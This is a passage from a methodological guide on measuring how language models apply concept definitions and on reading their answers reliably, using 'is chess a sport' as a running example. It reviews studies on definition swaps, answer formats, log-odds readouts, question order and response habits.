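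Some answers will also change for reasons unrelated to the definitions. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, keeping every definition the same, 21.2 per cent of the answers changed. The same codebook had raised the models' average score from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633, where 1 is perfect. Models can therefore benefit from definitions and still apply them inconsistently. Changing a definition is informative only if it changes more answers than an edit that should make no difference, such as reordering the entries.

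### Swapping definitions between labels

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta et al., 2026) reports the most thorough swap test, which used three datasets labelled by human coders. CCC contains news reports of US protests, sorted into eight categories such as "rally" and "march". BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories, and Manifesto contains sentences from party programmes, sorted into 49 policy categories.

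They moved every definition to a different label and told the model to use the resulting codebook. If the definition of a rally now stood under "march", a report of a rally should get the label "march". They tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each dataset. These are the average results, in per cent, for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model:

| Dataset | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
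|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| BFRS | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifesto | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

In all three datasets, Mistral-7B kept the original label more often than it followed the moved definition. But on BFRS and Manifesto most answers matched neither, which looks more like general error than reliance on the old labels. The model was not very accurate even with the codebook intact. Its weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 on CCC, 0.55 on BFRS and 0.42 on Manifesto, so we shouldn't expect it to follow the moved definitions anywhere near 100 per cent of the time.

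Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large, did somewhat better on two of the datasets in a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement. It followed the moved definition for 24.5 per cent of the documents in both CCC and BFRS, and kept the original label for 57 per cent in CCC and 45 per cent in BFRS. On Manifesto it never followed the moved definition.

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether *fine-tuning*, further training on examples of the task, would make models follow definitions more closely. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human-labelled examples from each dataset and repeated the swaps. Agreement with the original labels rose by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Adherence to the moved definitions fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on CCC. The only reliable increase was 2 points, for Llama on Manifesto.

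This is not surprising, because the training examples carried the original labels. It matters to anyone who uses accuracy as evidence that a model follows a codebook, because fine-tuning also made all six more accurate under the original definitions. The audit used Halterman and Keith's versions of the datasets, and they had reported that fine-tuning could improve performance by up to 55 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from learning how the human coders used each label, rather than from following the definitions more closely.

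Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues gave the models labelled texts that resembled the one to be classified. When every definition had moved but these examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against the new codebook. Relabelling the examples to match the moved definitions raised its score to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could therefore label a rally as a march, but only when the examples were labelled that way too. If the sports researcher puts "football: yes, chess: no" above a definition that includes chess, the examples will probably influence the answers a lot, perhaps more than the definition does.

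### Changing a single clause

A swap tests whether a model will attach a familiar rule to the wrong name, but most people who supply a definition want the model to slightly adjust the boundary of a familiar concept. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, using 25 published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each competing definition as "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate".

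One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under ACLED's definition, which requires at least three people, and excluded it under another that requires 50. In another text, dozens of nurses picket a hospital at the start of a strike. The models included it under the CCC's 2021 rules and excluded it under the 2024 rules, which no longer cover strikes. Each time, the models' reasons for excluding the text mentioned the clause that had changed.

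The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often a clause has its intended effect. The researchers had planned to calculate a rate for each kind of clause but did not report one. Their main measure, *definition sensitivity*, is the share of texts whose label changes between two competing definitions. Most of these definitions differ in several ways at once. Definition sensitivity for protest was 40 to 47 per cent, depending on the model. Rewording a definition while keeping its rules changed only 6 to 12 per cent of the labels. Across all six concepts and three models, changing the definition always changed more labels on average than rewording it.

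The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) counts failed assassination attempts, and a stricter version of its definition differs only in requiring that the attack kill the target. Adding this requirement changed 19.5 to 29.2 per cent of the labels, while rewording a definition without changing the concept changed 11.7 to 15.2 per cent. For Qwen, the two percentages differed by only about 4 points.

High sensitivity does not always mean that a model is following definitions closely. Sonnet's sensitivity for fake news was 61 per cent, the highest in the study, but the texts were single sentences without the information about their source that some of the definitions require. Sonnet mostly gave every text in a batch the same label, and when it labelled one batch of 50 again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". Low sensitivity can also mislead. Sensitivity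 for hate speech was 5 per cent or less, but the models found hardly any hate speech in those texts under any definition, so there were few labels for a definition to change. The descriptions of activities in the sports study therefore need to mention every feature that a clause refers to, and some of the activities must fit one of the competing definitions but not another.

### A stricter definition should accept fewer cases

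Adding a requirement to a definition can remove cases but never add any. For example, every activity that counts as "a contest with agreed rules that involves strenuous effort" also counts as "a contest with agreed rules". If a model accepts snooker under the stricter definition but rejects it under the looser one, it has made a mistake, and the researcher can tell without deciding whether snooker is a sport or takes strenuous effort.

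Mamaev and colleagues ran this check with the two GTD definitions. A model that includes a text under the stricter definition should also include it under the looser one. The three models did so for 90.4 to 95.5 per cent of such texts. The remaining 5 to 10 per cent are contradictions, but they don't necessarily show that the models misunderstood the added requirement, since Sonnet changed 12.2 per cent of its labels when it labelled some of the assassination texts again with identical prompts.

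A model that ignored both definitions and always used its default concept would pass this check perfectly, because its answers would never change. The researcher therefore also has to confirm that some answers change, and that nearly all of those changes are in the right direction. Given the CCC's stricter 2024 rules instead of its 2021 rules, Gemma changed 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way. Qwen changed 284 and 8, and Sonnet changed 309 and 14. Random changes would have been split much more evenly between the two directions.

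Totals can hide this. Sonnet moved a net 295 of the 3,249 texts (about 9 per cent) from "include" to "exclude", but the share it included fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Texts that moved from "indeterminate" to "include" must have made up most of the difference. Someone who looked only at the overall share would have concluded that the revision barely affected Sonnet's classifications.

### Why the results differ

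Models appear to follow a supplied definition fairly closely in the clause tests, but much less closely in the swap tests. This may be because the clause study used better models. The models that Mishra and colleagues tested are years older than the three in the clause study, and most are much smaller. But no model appears in both studies, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests.

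How much a model responds to a definition depends on the task as well as the model. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models every pairing of labels and definitions in four tasks. They scored the answers with a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 for chance. When the definitions were matched with the wrong labels, the score of Phi-3, a small model, fell from 0.32 to 0.11 at sorting posts about mental health, but only from 0.24 to 0.23 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the first task and from 0.83 to 0.74 on the second.

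Mohammadi and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that it did not put the supplied definitions first, although they conclude that models generally do. They treat a fall in the score as a sign that a model relies on the definitions, which makes sense only if the correct labels stayed the same when the definitions moved. The sentence task has three labels, so there are five wrong ways to pair labels with definitions. Three of them exchange two definitions. Because the labels are equally common in GPT-4's sample, a model that followed these definitions perfectly would score 0. The other two pairings move all three definitions, and the same model would score −0.5. Its average over the five would therefore be (3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5))/5 = −0.2, far below GPT-4's 0.74. On this reading, the study's results are closer to those of the later swap test than its conclusion suggests.

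The subject matter doesn't explain the contrast either, since both 2026 studies include protests. A more promising explanation is how strongly the definition conflicts with the familiar word. Calling a march a rally contradicts what the model has learned about both words, whereas a minimum of 50 participants is a rule that a protest researcher might well adopt. The answer format also differed. In the clause study the models answered "include" or "exclude", which don't favour any particular concept of protest, while in the swap test they answered with the familiar category names.

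Mishra and colleagues found some evidence that category names matter. In one experiment, they swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally" but left examples with the old labels in the prompt. Replacing the category names with meaningless identifiers raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.22 to 0.48 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.28 to 0.45. For "assassination" and "terrorism", the same replacement raised each model's score by only about 0.03.

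The degree of conflict between the supplied definition and the model's own concept does not fully explain the results. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a subtle change in the sentence task. They defined "entailment" to mean that the second sentence is possibly true given the first, rather than necessarily true. This changes the meaning considerably, but GPT-4 scored 0.83 with either version. When they gave it definitions that were plainly wrong, it declined to answer. A refusal does not show whether the model was applying its default concept or the supplied definition, so researchers should count refusals separately.

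Running both kinds of test on the same recent model, with the same texts, would show how much the type of conflict matters. Until someone does this, finding that a model applies a minimum crowd size is weak evidence that it would apply a definition of sport that excludes football. The clause test is more useful for the sports study because it examines where the boundary lies.

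## Asking the question and recording the answer

After choosing the activities and deciding whether to define "sport", a researcher still has to turn each reply into a yes or a no. Suppose she asks "Is chess a sport?" and the model replies, "Yes and no. The Olympic committee recognises it, but most people wouldn't call it one." She would record a yes if she counted only the first word, but undecided if she read the whole reply. If she had asked for a single word, the model might have answered "No". The *readout* is the combination of question form, answer format and reading rule that determines the recorded answer.

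### The system prompt and the answer format

Most models accept a *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the conversation and applies throughout. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers affect later ones, compared two system prompts. One told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the other that it was a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The survey prompt has the model play someone else, so it suits a study of simulated respondents. A researcher who wants to measure the model's default concept of sport should use a plain assistant prompt, or whatever prompt the model will have when people use it.

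She also has to decide how freely the model can answer. Huang and colleagues tried four answer formats in their study of moral judgments. The table shows their instructions, adapted to chess, and the share of replies in their study that took a clear side.

| Answer format | Instruction | Replies that took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | Answer in one sentence. | 85 |
| Verdict first | Start your sentence with a verdict word. | 94 |
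| Yes or no first | Start with yes or no. | 99 |
| Lettered propositions | Q: Chess is a sport. M: Chess is not a sport. Answer with one letter. | 99 |

In the lettered format, each letter stands for a complete statement, so it is clear what an answer affirms. But a model may favour a particular letter or position, so the researcher has to present the options in both orders. One-word answers have a similar problem, so Armstrong used two versions of each system prompt, one asking for "Yes or No" and the other for "No or Yes", and averaged the results.

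### Token probabilities or generated text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher can read the model's written reply, or she can look at the probabilities for the first token before the model writes anything. The probabilities show how close the model was to answering the other way, which a single written yes or no does not.

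Since "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are different tokens, she has to add up the variants. Armstrong does this with the *log-odds of yes*:

ℓ = log Σ p(t) over the "yes" tokens − log Σ p(t) over the "no" tokens

In this invented example, the model is about to answer the question about chess.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 |
| yes | 0.16 |
| Yes, with a space before it | 0.02 |
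| No | 0.36 |
| no | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The "yes" tokens add up to 0.48 and the "no" tokens to 0.40, so the log-odds are ln(0.48/0.40) = ln 1.2 = 0.18. Zero would mean that the two answers were equally likely, so the model is slightly more likely to answer "yes". If the researcher had counted only the capitalised words without a space, she would have calculated ln(0.30/0.36) = −0.18 and concluded that "no" was more likely.

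The formula ignores the 0.12 on other tokens, which might begin replies such as "It depends" or "Chess is not". If all of these replies meant no, the total for no would be 0.52 and the model would lean toward no instead of yes. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) records this leftover probability at every step and checks whether any way of dividing it between the two answers would change the result.

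A model answering in free text can express the same answer in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". A reworded prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning is still 0.60. Dixon also warns against treating a number that the model writes, such as "70%", as one of these probabilities. The model produces that number as text, and it may reflect rounding or a convention for expressing confidence.

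Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences tends to favor shorter ones, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Chess is not a sport" could score lower than "Chess is a sport" just because it has an extra word. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for length, but it can change the results. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) scored eight models' answers using both summed and averaged log-probabilities. The average correlation between a 40-item questionnaire about values and another measure of the same values was 0.31 with sums and −0.04 with averages, although the paper's main conclusion held either way. Answers of a single word or letter mostly avoid this problem.

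Reading the answer from the first token also assumes that this token matches the reply the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two often differed in models trained to follow instructions, especially when a sensitive question made a refusal likely. A model about to write "I can't answer that" still assigns a small probability to "Yes" and to "No", and the formula turns their ratio into an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt, except in one model, whose two kinds of answer matched. Both papers tested multiple-choice questions on models that are now old. In Kang's spot checks on a newer model, each with 200 sampled pairs of answers, the written answers matched the probabilities.

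The choice between reading probabilities and counting written answers often depends on what the developer makes available. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could obtain the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens but none for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. For such models, the researcher has to ask the question repeatedly and count the written answers. She also needs to set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token, above zero. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so ten runs would normally give the same answer.

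Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and when they do, the first token is part of the reasoning. The researcher could look at the probabilities where the answer begins, but by then the reasoning will usually have determined the answer, and another run might have led to a different one. Armstrong and Kang both switched reasoning off. Huang and colleagues switched it off for five of their eight models, used a low setting for one and left two on their defaults, so some of the differences they found between models may come from the settings. They did not vary the setting within a model, so their results don't show how much reasoning changes an answer. If people will use the model with reasoning on, the researcher should measure it that way and count the answers over repeated runs.

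### Refusals and "it depends"

Suppose the model answers the chess question 100 times in its own words, giving 20 yeses, 40 noes and 40 replies of "it depends". The yes-rate is 33 per cent (20/60) if the researcher drops the undecided replies, 40 per cent if she counts each of them as half a yes, and 20 per cent if she counts only the clear yeses out of all 100 replies.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) takes the second approach, dividing a reply with no valid option equally among all the options on the grounds that it provides no information. Huang and colleagues take the first. They also tried counting undecided sentences as halfway between the two answers, but this did not make the free sentences agree more closely with the lettered answers.

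Neither method is ideal for measuring a concept. A researcher who gets the reply "It depends on whether a sport has to be physical" learns that chess is a borderline item for this model, and why, but she learns nothing about chess from a refusal. She could adopt the four categories that Huang and colleagues use: the reply affirms the statement, denies it, takes both sides or adds conditions, or takes no position. If she reports all four counts, readers can calculate whichever yes-rate they prefer.

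The researcher also needs a rule for replies such as "Yes, although some people disagree". In Huang and colleagues' study, a model sorted the replies into categories, and native speakers who checked 400 of them disagreed with the model on 18. The model had put all 18 in the category for both sides or conditions. These replies typically took a side and then added a reservation, and the native speakers counted them as taking that side.

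Forcing the model to choose makes undecided replies rare, but it does not resolve the model's indecision. A forced "No" about chess, for example, may reflect only an answering habit. The researcher could run a pilot with free-form answers to see which activities produce "it depends", and then use a forced format for the main measurement.

### Reading the same reply twice

The most thorough comparison of readouts so far is by Huang and colleagues, who call their set of tests FAR-6. They collected 1,104,574 replies from eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google), Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) and Medium 3.5 (Mistral). The questions were about up to 105 short stories of acceptable, contested and clearly wrong behaviour, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The Korean and French sets had only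 45 stories. The main analysis uses 839,230 of the replies.

They combined the four answer formats with four ways of asking:

- Plain: "Was what Finn did wrong?"
- Alternative: "Was what Finn did wrong or right?"
- Or-not: "Was what Finn did wrong, or not?"
- Negative: "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

They then interpreted the replies using two methods. The first applied a fixed rule to the opening alone, counting "yes" as affirming the term named in the question and "no" as affirming its opposite. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted. They gave each story a score between 0 and 1, averaged over questions with opposite terms such as "wrong" and "right". One model's scores in one language make up a *profile*, so each method gives 48 profiles.

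For plain questions, the readout made little difference to the profiles. Profiles from free sentences correlated at 0.92 with those from lettered propositions and at 0.93 with those from verdict-first sentences (medians over the 48 combinations of model and language). When the researchers read the same yes-or-no-first replies both ways, the two profiles correlated at 0.99, and stories' scores differed by only 0.02 on average. A reply that opens with "Yes" to "Was what Finn did wrong?" nearly always goes on to say that it was wrong.

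For negative questions, the same comparison gave a correlation of 0.67 and an average difference of 0.25. The correlation was below zero for some combinations of model and language. The opening word and the sentence conflicted in 31.3 per cent of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3 per cent for plain questions.

The models had not changed their judgments. The sentences they wrote in reply to negative questions produced profiles that correlated at 0.94 with those from free sentences. The error came from the rule for interpreting "yes". A "yes" to "Do you not agree that chess is a sport?" can mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I do not agree". Linguists have described both conventions in human languages. In Japanese, "hai" in reply to a neutral negative question usually confirms the negative, while German and French have words for rejecting it, "doch" and "si".

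The convention a model followed depended on the exact wording of the question. In 99 per cent of replies to English questions beginning "Don't you think", "yes" meant what the fixed rule assumed, but the figure was 22 per cent for English questions such as "Do you not agree?" and "Do you not oppose?". For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", it was 97 per cent in English but 21 per cent for the closest Chinese equivalents. Models also differed within a language. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly used "yes" to mean that they did oppose, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly used it to mean that they did not.

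Comparing the scores with published human ratings of how wrong the acts were showed the same pattern. Scores from free sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the ratings, whether the question was plain or negative. For scores from the opening word, the correlation fell from 0.60 with plain questions to 0.25 with negative ones. The sports researcher can avoid this problem by asking plain questions. If she needs a negative one, she should read the whole answer or use lettered propositions.

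Her results would then depend on the judge, which also makes mistakes. Two other judge models agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.5 and 97.2 per cent of the replies they checked, and native speakers of four languages agreed with it on 95.5 per cent. No human checked the Korean or French replies. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the eight models studied, so it judged some of its own answers.

Huang and colleagues also had three Claude judges, running with more reasoning, re-examine cases in which the opening word and the sentence conflicted. These judges agreed with the original reading of the sentence in 93 to 96 per cent of cases for negative questions, but in only about half for plain questions. Many of the few conflicts on plain questions were therefore errors by the original judge, and the opening word was more reliable. The checks show that the judges agree with each other, but a shared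 bias could also produce that agreement.

The high correlations for plain questions are also partly due to the clear cases. Every model condemns the clearly wrong acts and accepts the clearly acceptable ones, which raises any correlation between profiles. After the researchers subtracted the models' shared view of each story and each model's average, the median correlation between free sentences and lettered propositions fell from 0.92 to 0.49. Clear cases on a sports list would have the same effect, so a researcher should compare formats separately on the borderline items.

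The lettered answers preserved more of what was distinctive about each model. After removing the shared view, the researchers looked for the profile most similar to each of the 48. This profile came from the same model in another language in 39 cases with lettered propositions, but in only 15 with free sentences, where chance would give about 5. A possible reason is that free sentences left less room for models to differ, since they gave 81 per cent of the stories a score of exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49 per cent for letters. But some of the intermediate scores for letters arose because the model changed its answer when the options changed places, so a more graded score is not always a better measurement.

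### Why each example needs a fresh conversation

Asking about each of the twenty activities in a separate conversation keeps the model from seeing its earlier answers, though it takes longer than asking about them all in one. Armstrong shows that even one earlier answer can change the next.

He tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, ranging from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He asked six questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For example, he asked whether chess is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Pairing each question with every other question about the same thing, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

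For each pair, Armstrong put the first question in the conversation and inserted an answer as if the model had given it, "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. He then asked the second question and measured the log-odds of yes. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the result. He calls the difference the *coupling*:

κ = ℓ(second question, after "Yes") − ℓ(second question, after "No")

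Suppose the first question is whether chess is a sport and the second is whether it is mainly a hobby. In this invented example, the log-odds of yes to the second question are −1.0 if the first answer was "Yes" and 0.5 if it was "No", so the coupling is −1.5. The probability that the model calls chess mainly a hobby is 27 per cent after "Yes" and 62 per cent after "No".

Some coupling is reasonable, since an activity that is a sport may be less likely to be mainly a hobby. But if such links between questions explained all of the coupling, its direction should have been mostly the same across models. The share of pairs in which a "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely instead ranged from 12 per cent in one model to 100 per cent in another. The average change in the probability of yes was between 0.06 and 0.22 in 21 of the models, and 0.71 in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

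The system prompt could reverse the effect. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed a positive coupling in 12 per cent of pairs when it played a survey respondent and in 81 per cent when it played a helpful assistant. The other five models that Armstrong tested with both prompts changed much less.

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models, which represent each token as a long list of numbers. He subtracted the list for an inserted "No" from the list for an inserted "Yes", which gave a direction in the space of these numbers. The directions for different questions had a large part in common. He removed this shared direction by fixing each list's position along it at the average for ordinary text, in the layers where the model passes the earlier answer on to later tokens. After this, no more than 17 per cent of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left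 at least 75 per cent in the instruction-trained models.

However, removing the direction is not a good way to clean up a measurement. In Gemma-2-27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 15. Leaving the first token of the text untouched prevented nearly all of this damage, but in three of the 19 instruction-trained models, the removal still reversed 22 to 40 per cent of the answers to questions asked on their own. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no, so removing it could change the answers the researcher wants to measure. Using a fresh conversation avoids these side effects and works with any model.

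Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them, and he always asked two questions about the same thing. The sports list has one question about many things, so earlier answers may influence later ones differently. Earlier answers would also work like labelled examples in the prompt, which can affect a model's classifications more than a definition does. If people use a model to grade one item after another in a single conversation, it should also be tested that way, but as a separate measurement.

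### Question order and near-certain answers

Order matters for people as well. In a 1997 poll that Kang describes, Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half in the opposite order. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50 per cent of those asked about him first and 57 per cent of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68 and 60 per cent.

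The probability that a respondent gave different answers about the two men hardly changed, however. It was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. Researchers have found the same regularity, at least approximately, in 72 sets of human data. It is known as the *QQ equality*, for "quantum question", because it follows from a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. For two questions A and B, define

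q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first)

The equality holds when q is zero, which can happen even when order has a large effect. In an invented example, people asked only one question accept chess as a sport 20 per cent of the time and darts 80 per cent. When asked both, they repeat their first answer half the time and otherwise answer the second question as if it were the only one. Whichever game comes second is then accepted 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for chess and 80 per cent for darts when they come first. But the two answers differ with a probability of 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34 in either order, so q is zero. Kang proves that this kind of repetition always satisfies the equality, which therefore gives no special support to the quantum model.

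Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 satisfies the equality, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. For each pair, he measured the probability of each answer to the first question. He then inserted each answer in turn, measured the probabilities of the answers to the second question, and combined the two sets of probabilities. He repeated this with the questions in reverse order. With a tolerance of 0.02, the equality held for 5 pairs and failed for 13.

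Kang concludes little from this because 17 of the 18 pairs were *saturated*, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. When he had the model play a survey respondent from the year of the original survey, 7 of the 8 pairs he could use were still saturated. A poll result of 60 per cent reflects disagreement among people, whereas the model's probabilities are like those of a single respondent who almost always gives the same answer. When the order affects the answer, the model tends to switch from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no.

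Near-certain answers were not stable either. For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with A or B, and Kang swapped what the letters stood for. In one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other. In four pairs, the equality held with only one of the assignments. A model that gives "chess is not a sport" a probability of 0.99 may therefore give the opposite answer when the researcher relabels the options.

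Kang's results come from one small model, the same one in which Armstrong found that the system prompt reversed the effect of earlier answers. Saturation is more widespread. Across Armstrong's 19 instruction-trained models, when the second question was asked on its own, its answer had a probability of at least 0.99 for about two thirds of the pairs. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that an instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 gave its preferred opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, while the version without this training spread its probability more widely. The training may be a cause of saturation, although the first word of a maths solution is not a yes-or-no judgment.

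For the sports study, saturation means that a model's probability of yes may be close to 0 or 1 even for activities that people argue about. Such probabilities still show how the model classifies the activities, but they are a poor measure of how borderline each one is. Log-odds spread out the extremes, so probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. Armstrong's internal measurements predicted changes in log-odds better for saturated answers than for uncertain ones, which is some reason to think that these differences are meaningful. But log-odds of 6.9 for darts and 4.6 for golf would not be enough to show that darts is the clearer case for the model without a check by another method.

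### What to record

Someone who wants to repeat the measurement needs more than the question. These are example entries for the sports study.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| System prompt | full text |
| Question | "Is [activity] a sport?" |
| Answer format | "Answer with a single word: Yes or No", with the words reversed in half of the runs |
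| Earlier conversation | none |
| Reasoning | off |
| Sampling | temperature 1, ten runs for each activity |
| Reading rule | tokens that count as yes and as no; name and instructions of any judge model |
| Undecided replies | separate counts for "it depends" and refusals |
| Leftover probability | highest value for any activity |

A researcher who runs the model herself should also record its numerical precision and how many conversations the computer processes at once. Armstrong ran five models both normally and with their weights compressed to 4 bits. The main results hardly changed, but in one model the share of pairs with a positive coupling fell from 16 to 8 per cent. Kang found that a later version of his software distorted replies when it generated many at once, but not when it generated them one at a time. He repeated his checks one at a time and reached the same verdicts.

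The *chat template*, which arranges the system prompt and messages into the text the model receives, also matters. Some templates have no place for a system prompt, and others put it after the first question. In these cases, Armstrong moved the instruction to the front. Kang stores a digital fingerprint of the template with every run so anyone can check that it hasn't changed.

The researcher should also keep the full replies, because the reading rule may turn out to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' first rule for verdict words misclassified the Japanese for "I do not oppose" as "oppose", because the negation comes at the end. They corrected this and some similar errors without having to ask the models again, and conflicts between the opening and the sentence fell from 12.5 to 1.2 per cent of the Japanese replies to plain questions in that format.

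## Separating the judgment from the wording of the question

Suppose the researcher finds that the log-odds of yes for "Is darts a sport?" are −1, which means the model answers "yes" about 27 per cent of the time. This could reflect either a strict concept of sport or a habit of answering "no", and she can't tell which by repeating the question.

### Why one wording is not enough

A simple model splits the log-odds of yes, ℓ, into three parts:

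ℓ = fit − threshold + habit

The fit is how well the activity matches the model's concept, and the threshold is the fit at which a model with no habit would answer "yes" half the time. The habit is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if towards "no". This is the formula Verheyen, Hampton and Storms used for students, with α set to 1 and a habit added. Raising the threshold by 1 has the same effect on ℓ as lowering the habit by 1, so answers to this one question cannot separate the two.

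The remedy is a *wording pair*, two questions about the same case in which opposite answers express the same judgment. "Is it true that darts is a sport?" and "Is it false that darts is a sport?" form such a pair. A model that counts darts as a sport should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A habit does not reverse in this way, since a pull towards the word "no" makes "yes" less likely for both questions. The log-odds of yes for the second question are therefore

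ℓ′ = −(fit − threshold) + habit

Half the difference between ℓ and ℓ′ is the judgment (fit minus threshold), and half their sum is the habit. In this invented example, two models give identical answers to the first question.

| | Strict model | No-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of darts | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 3 | 1 |
| Habit | 0 | −2 |
| Log-odds of yes, "Is it true…?" | −1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of yes, "Is it false…?" | 1 | −3 |
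| Half the difference (judgment) | −1 | 1 |
| Half the sum (habit) | 0 | −2 |

The strict model answers "yes" to the second question 73 per cent of the time, and the no-prone model only 5 per cent. The strict model rejects darts, and the no-prone model accepts it. The pair doesn't separate the fit from the threshold, but the researcher doesn't need to, because the applied concept includes the threshold.

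Perception researchers have the same problem. If a person or an animal reports "left" too often, one set of answers can't show whether it sees things too far to the left or just prefers that response, as *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, dealt with this by giving people two sets of instructions, each matching what they saw to the answers in a different way. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* adapts their method to the tilt of a striped patch, which people judge against an imaginary reference at the top or bottom of the screen. A preference for one response shifts the answers towards the same side for both references, while a visual bias shifts them differently for each.

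### The same calculation with percentages

The method also works with counts of written answers. Suppose the model answers "yes" to "Is it true that darts is a sport?" 40 per cent of the time and "yes" to "Is it false that darts is a sport?" 30 per cent of the time. It then calls darts a sport in 40 per cent of its answers to the first question and 70 per cent of its answers to the second.

- Judgment: (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55
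- Habit: (0.40 − 0.70)/2 = −0.15

The habit lowers the share of "yes" answers to each question by 15 percentage points. With the first question alone, the researcher would have put darts outside the model's concept, but with both questions, the researcher puts it just inside.

Studies report these quantities on different scales. Huang gives the habit as the full difference (−0.30 here) and the judgment as the sum minus 1 (0.10 here), so that both run from −1 to 1. Anyone comparing his figures with half-differences from another study has to double the half-differences first.

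Averaging percentages can give the wrong result near 0 and 100. Suppose that a model would call an activity a sport 95 per cent of the time and that a habit adds 15 points to "yes". The first question gives 100 per cent, the maximum, and the second gives 80, so the average is 90 instead of 95. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general rule that half of the amount cut off by the limit remains as an error in the average. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. For darts, the log-odds of "yes" to the two questions are −0.41 and −0.85, which gives a judgment of 0.22 and a habit of −0.63. A judgment of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of 0.55. Averaging the percentages gives the same result because darts is close to the boundary.

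### Which way models lean

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

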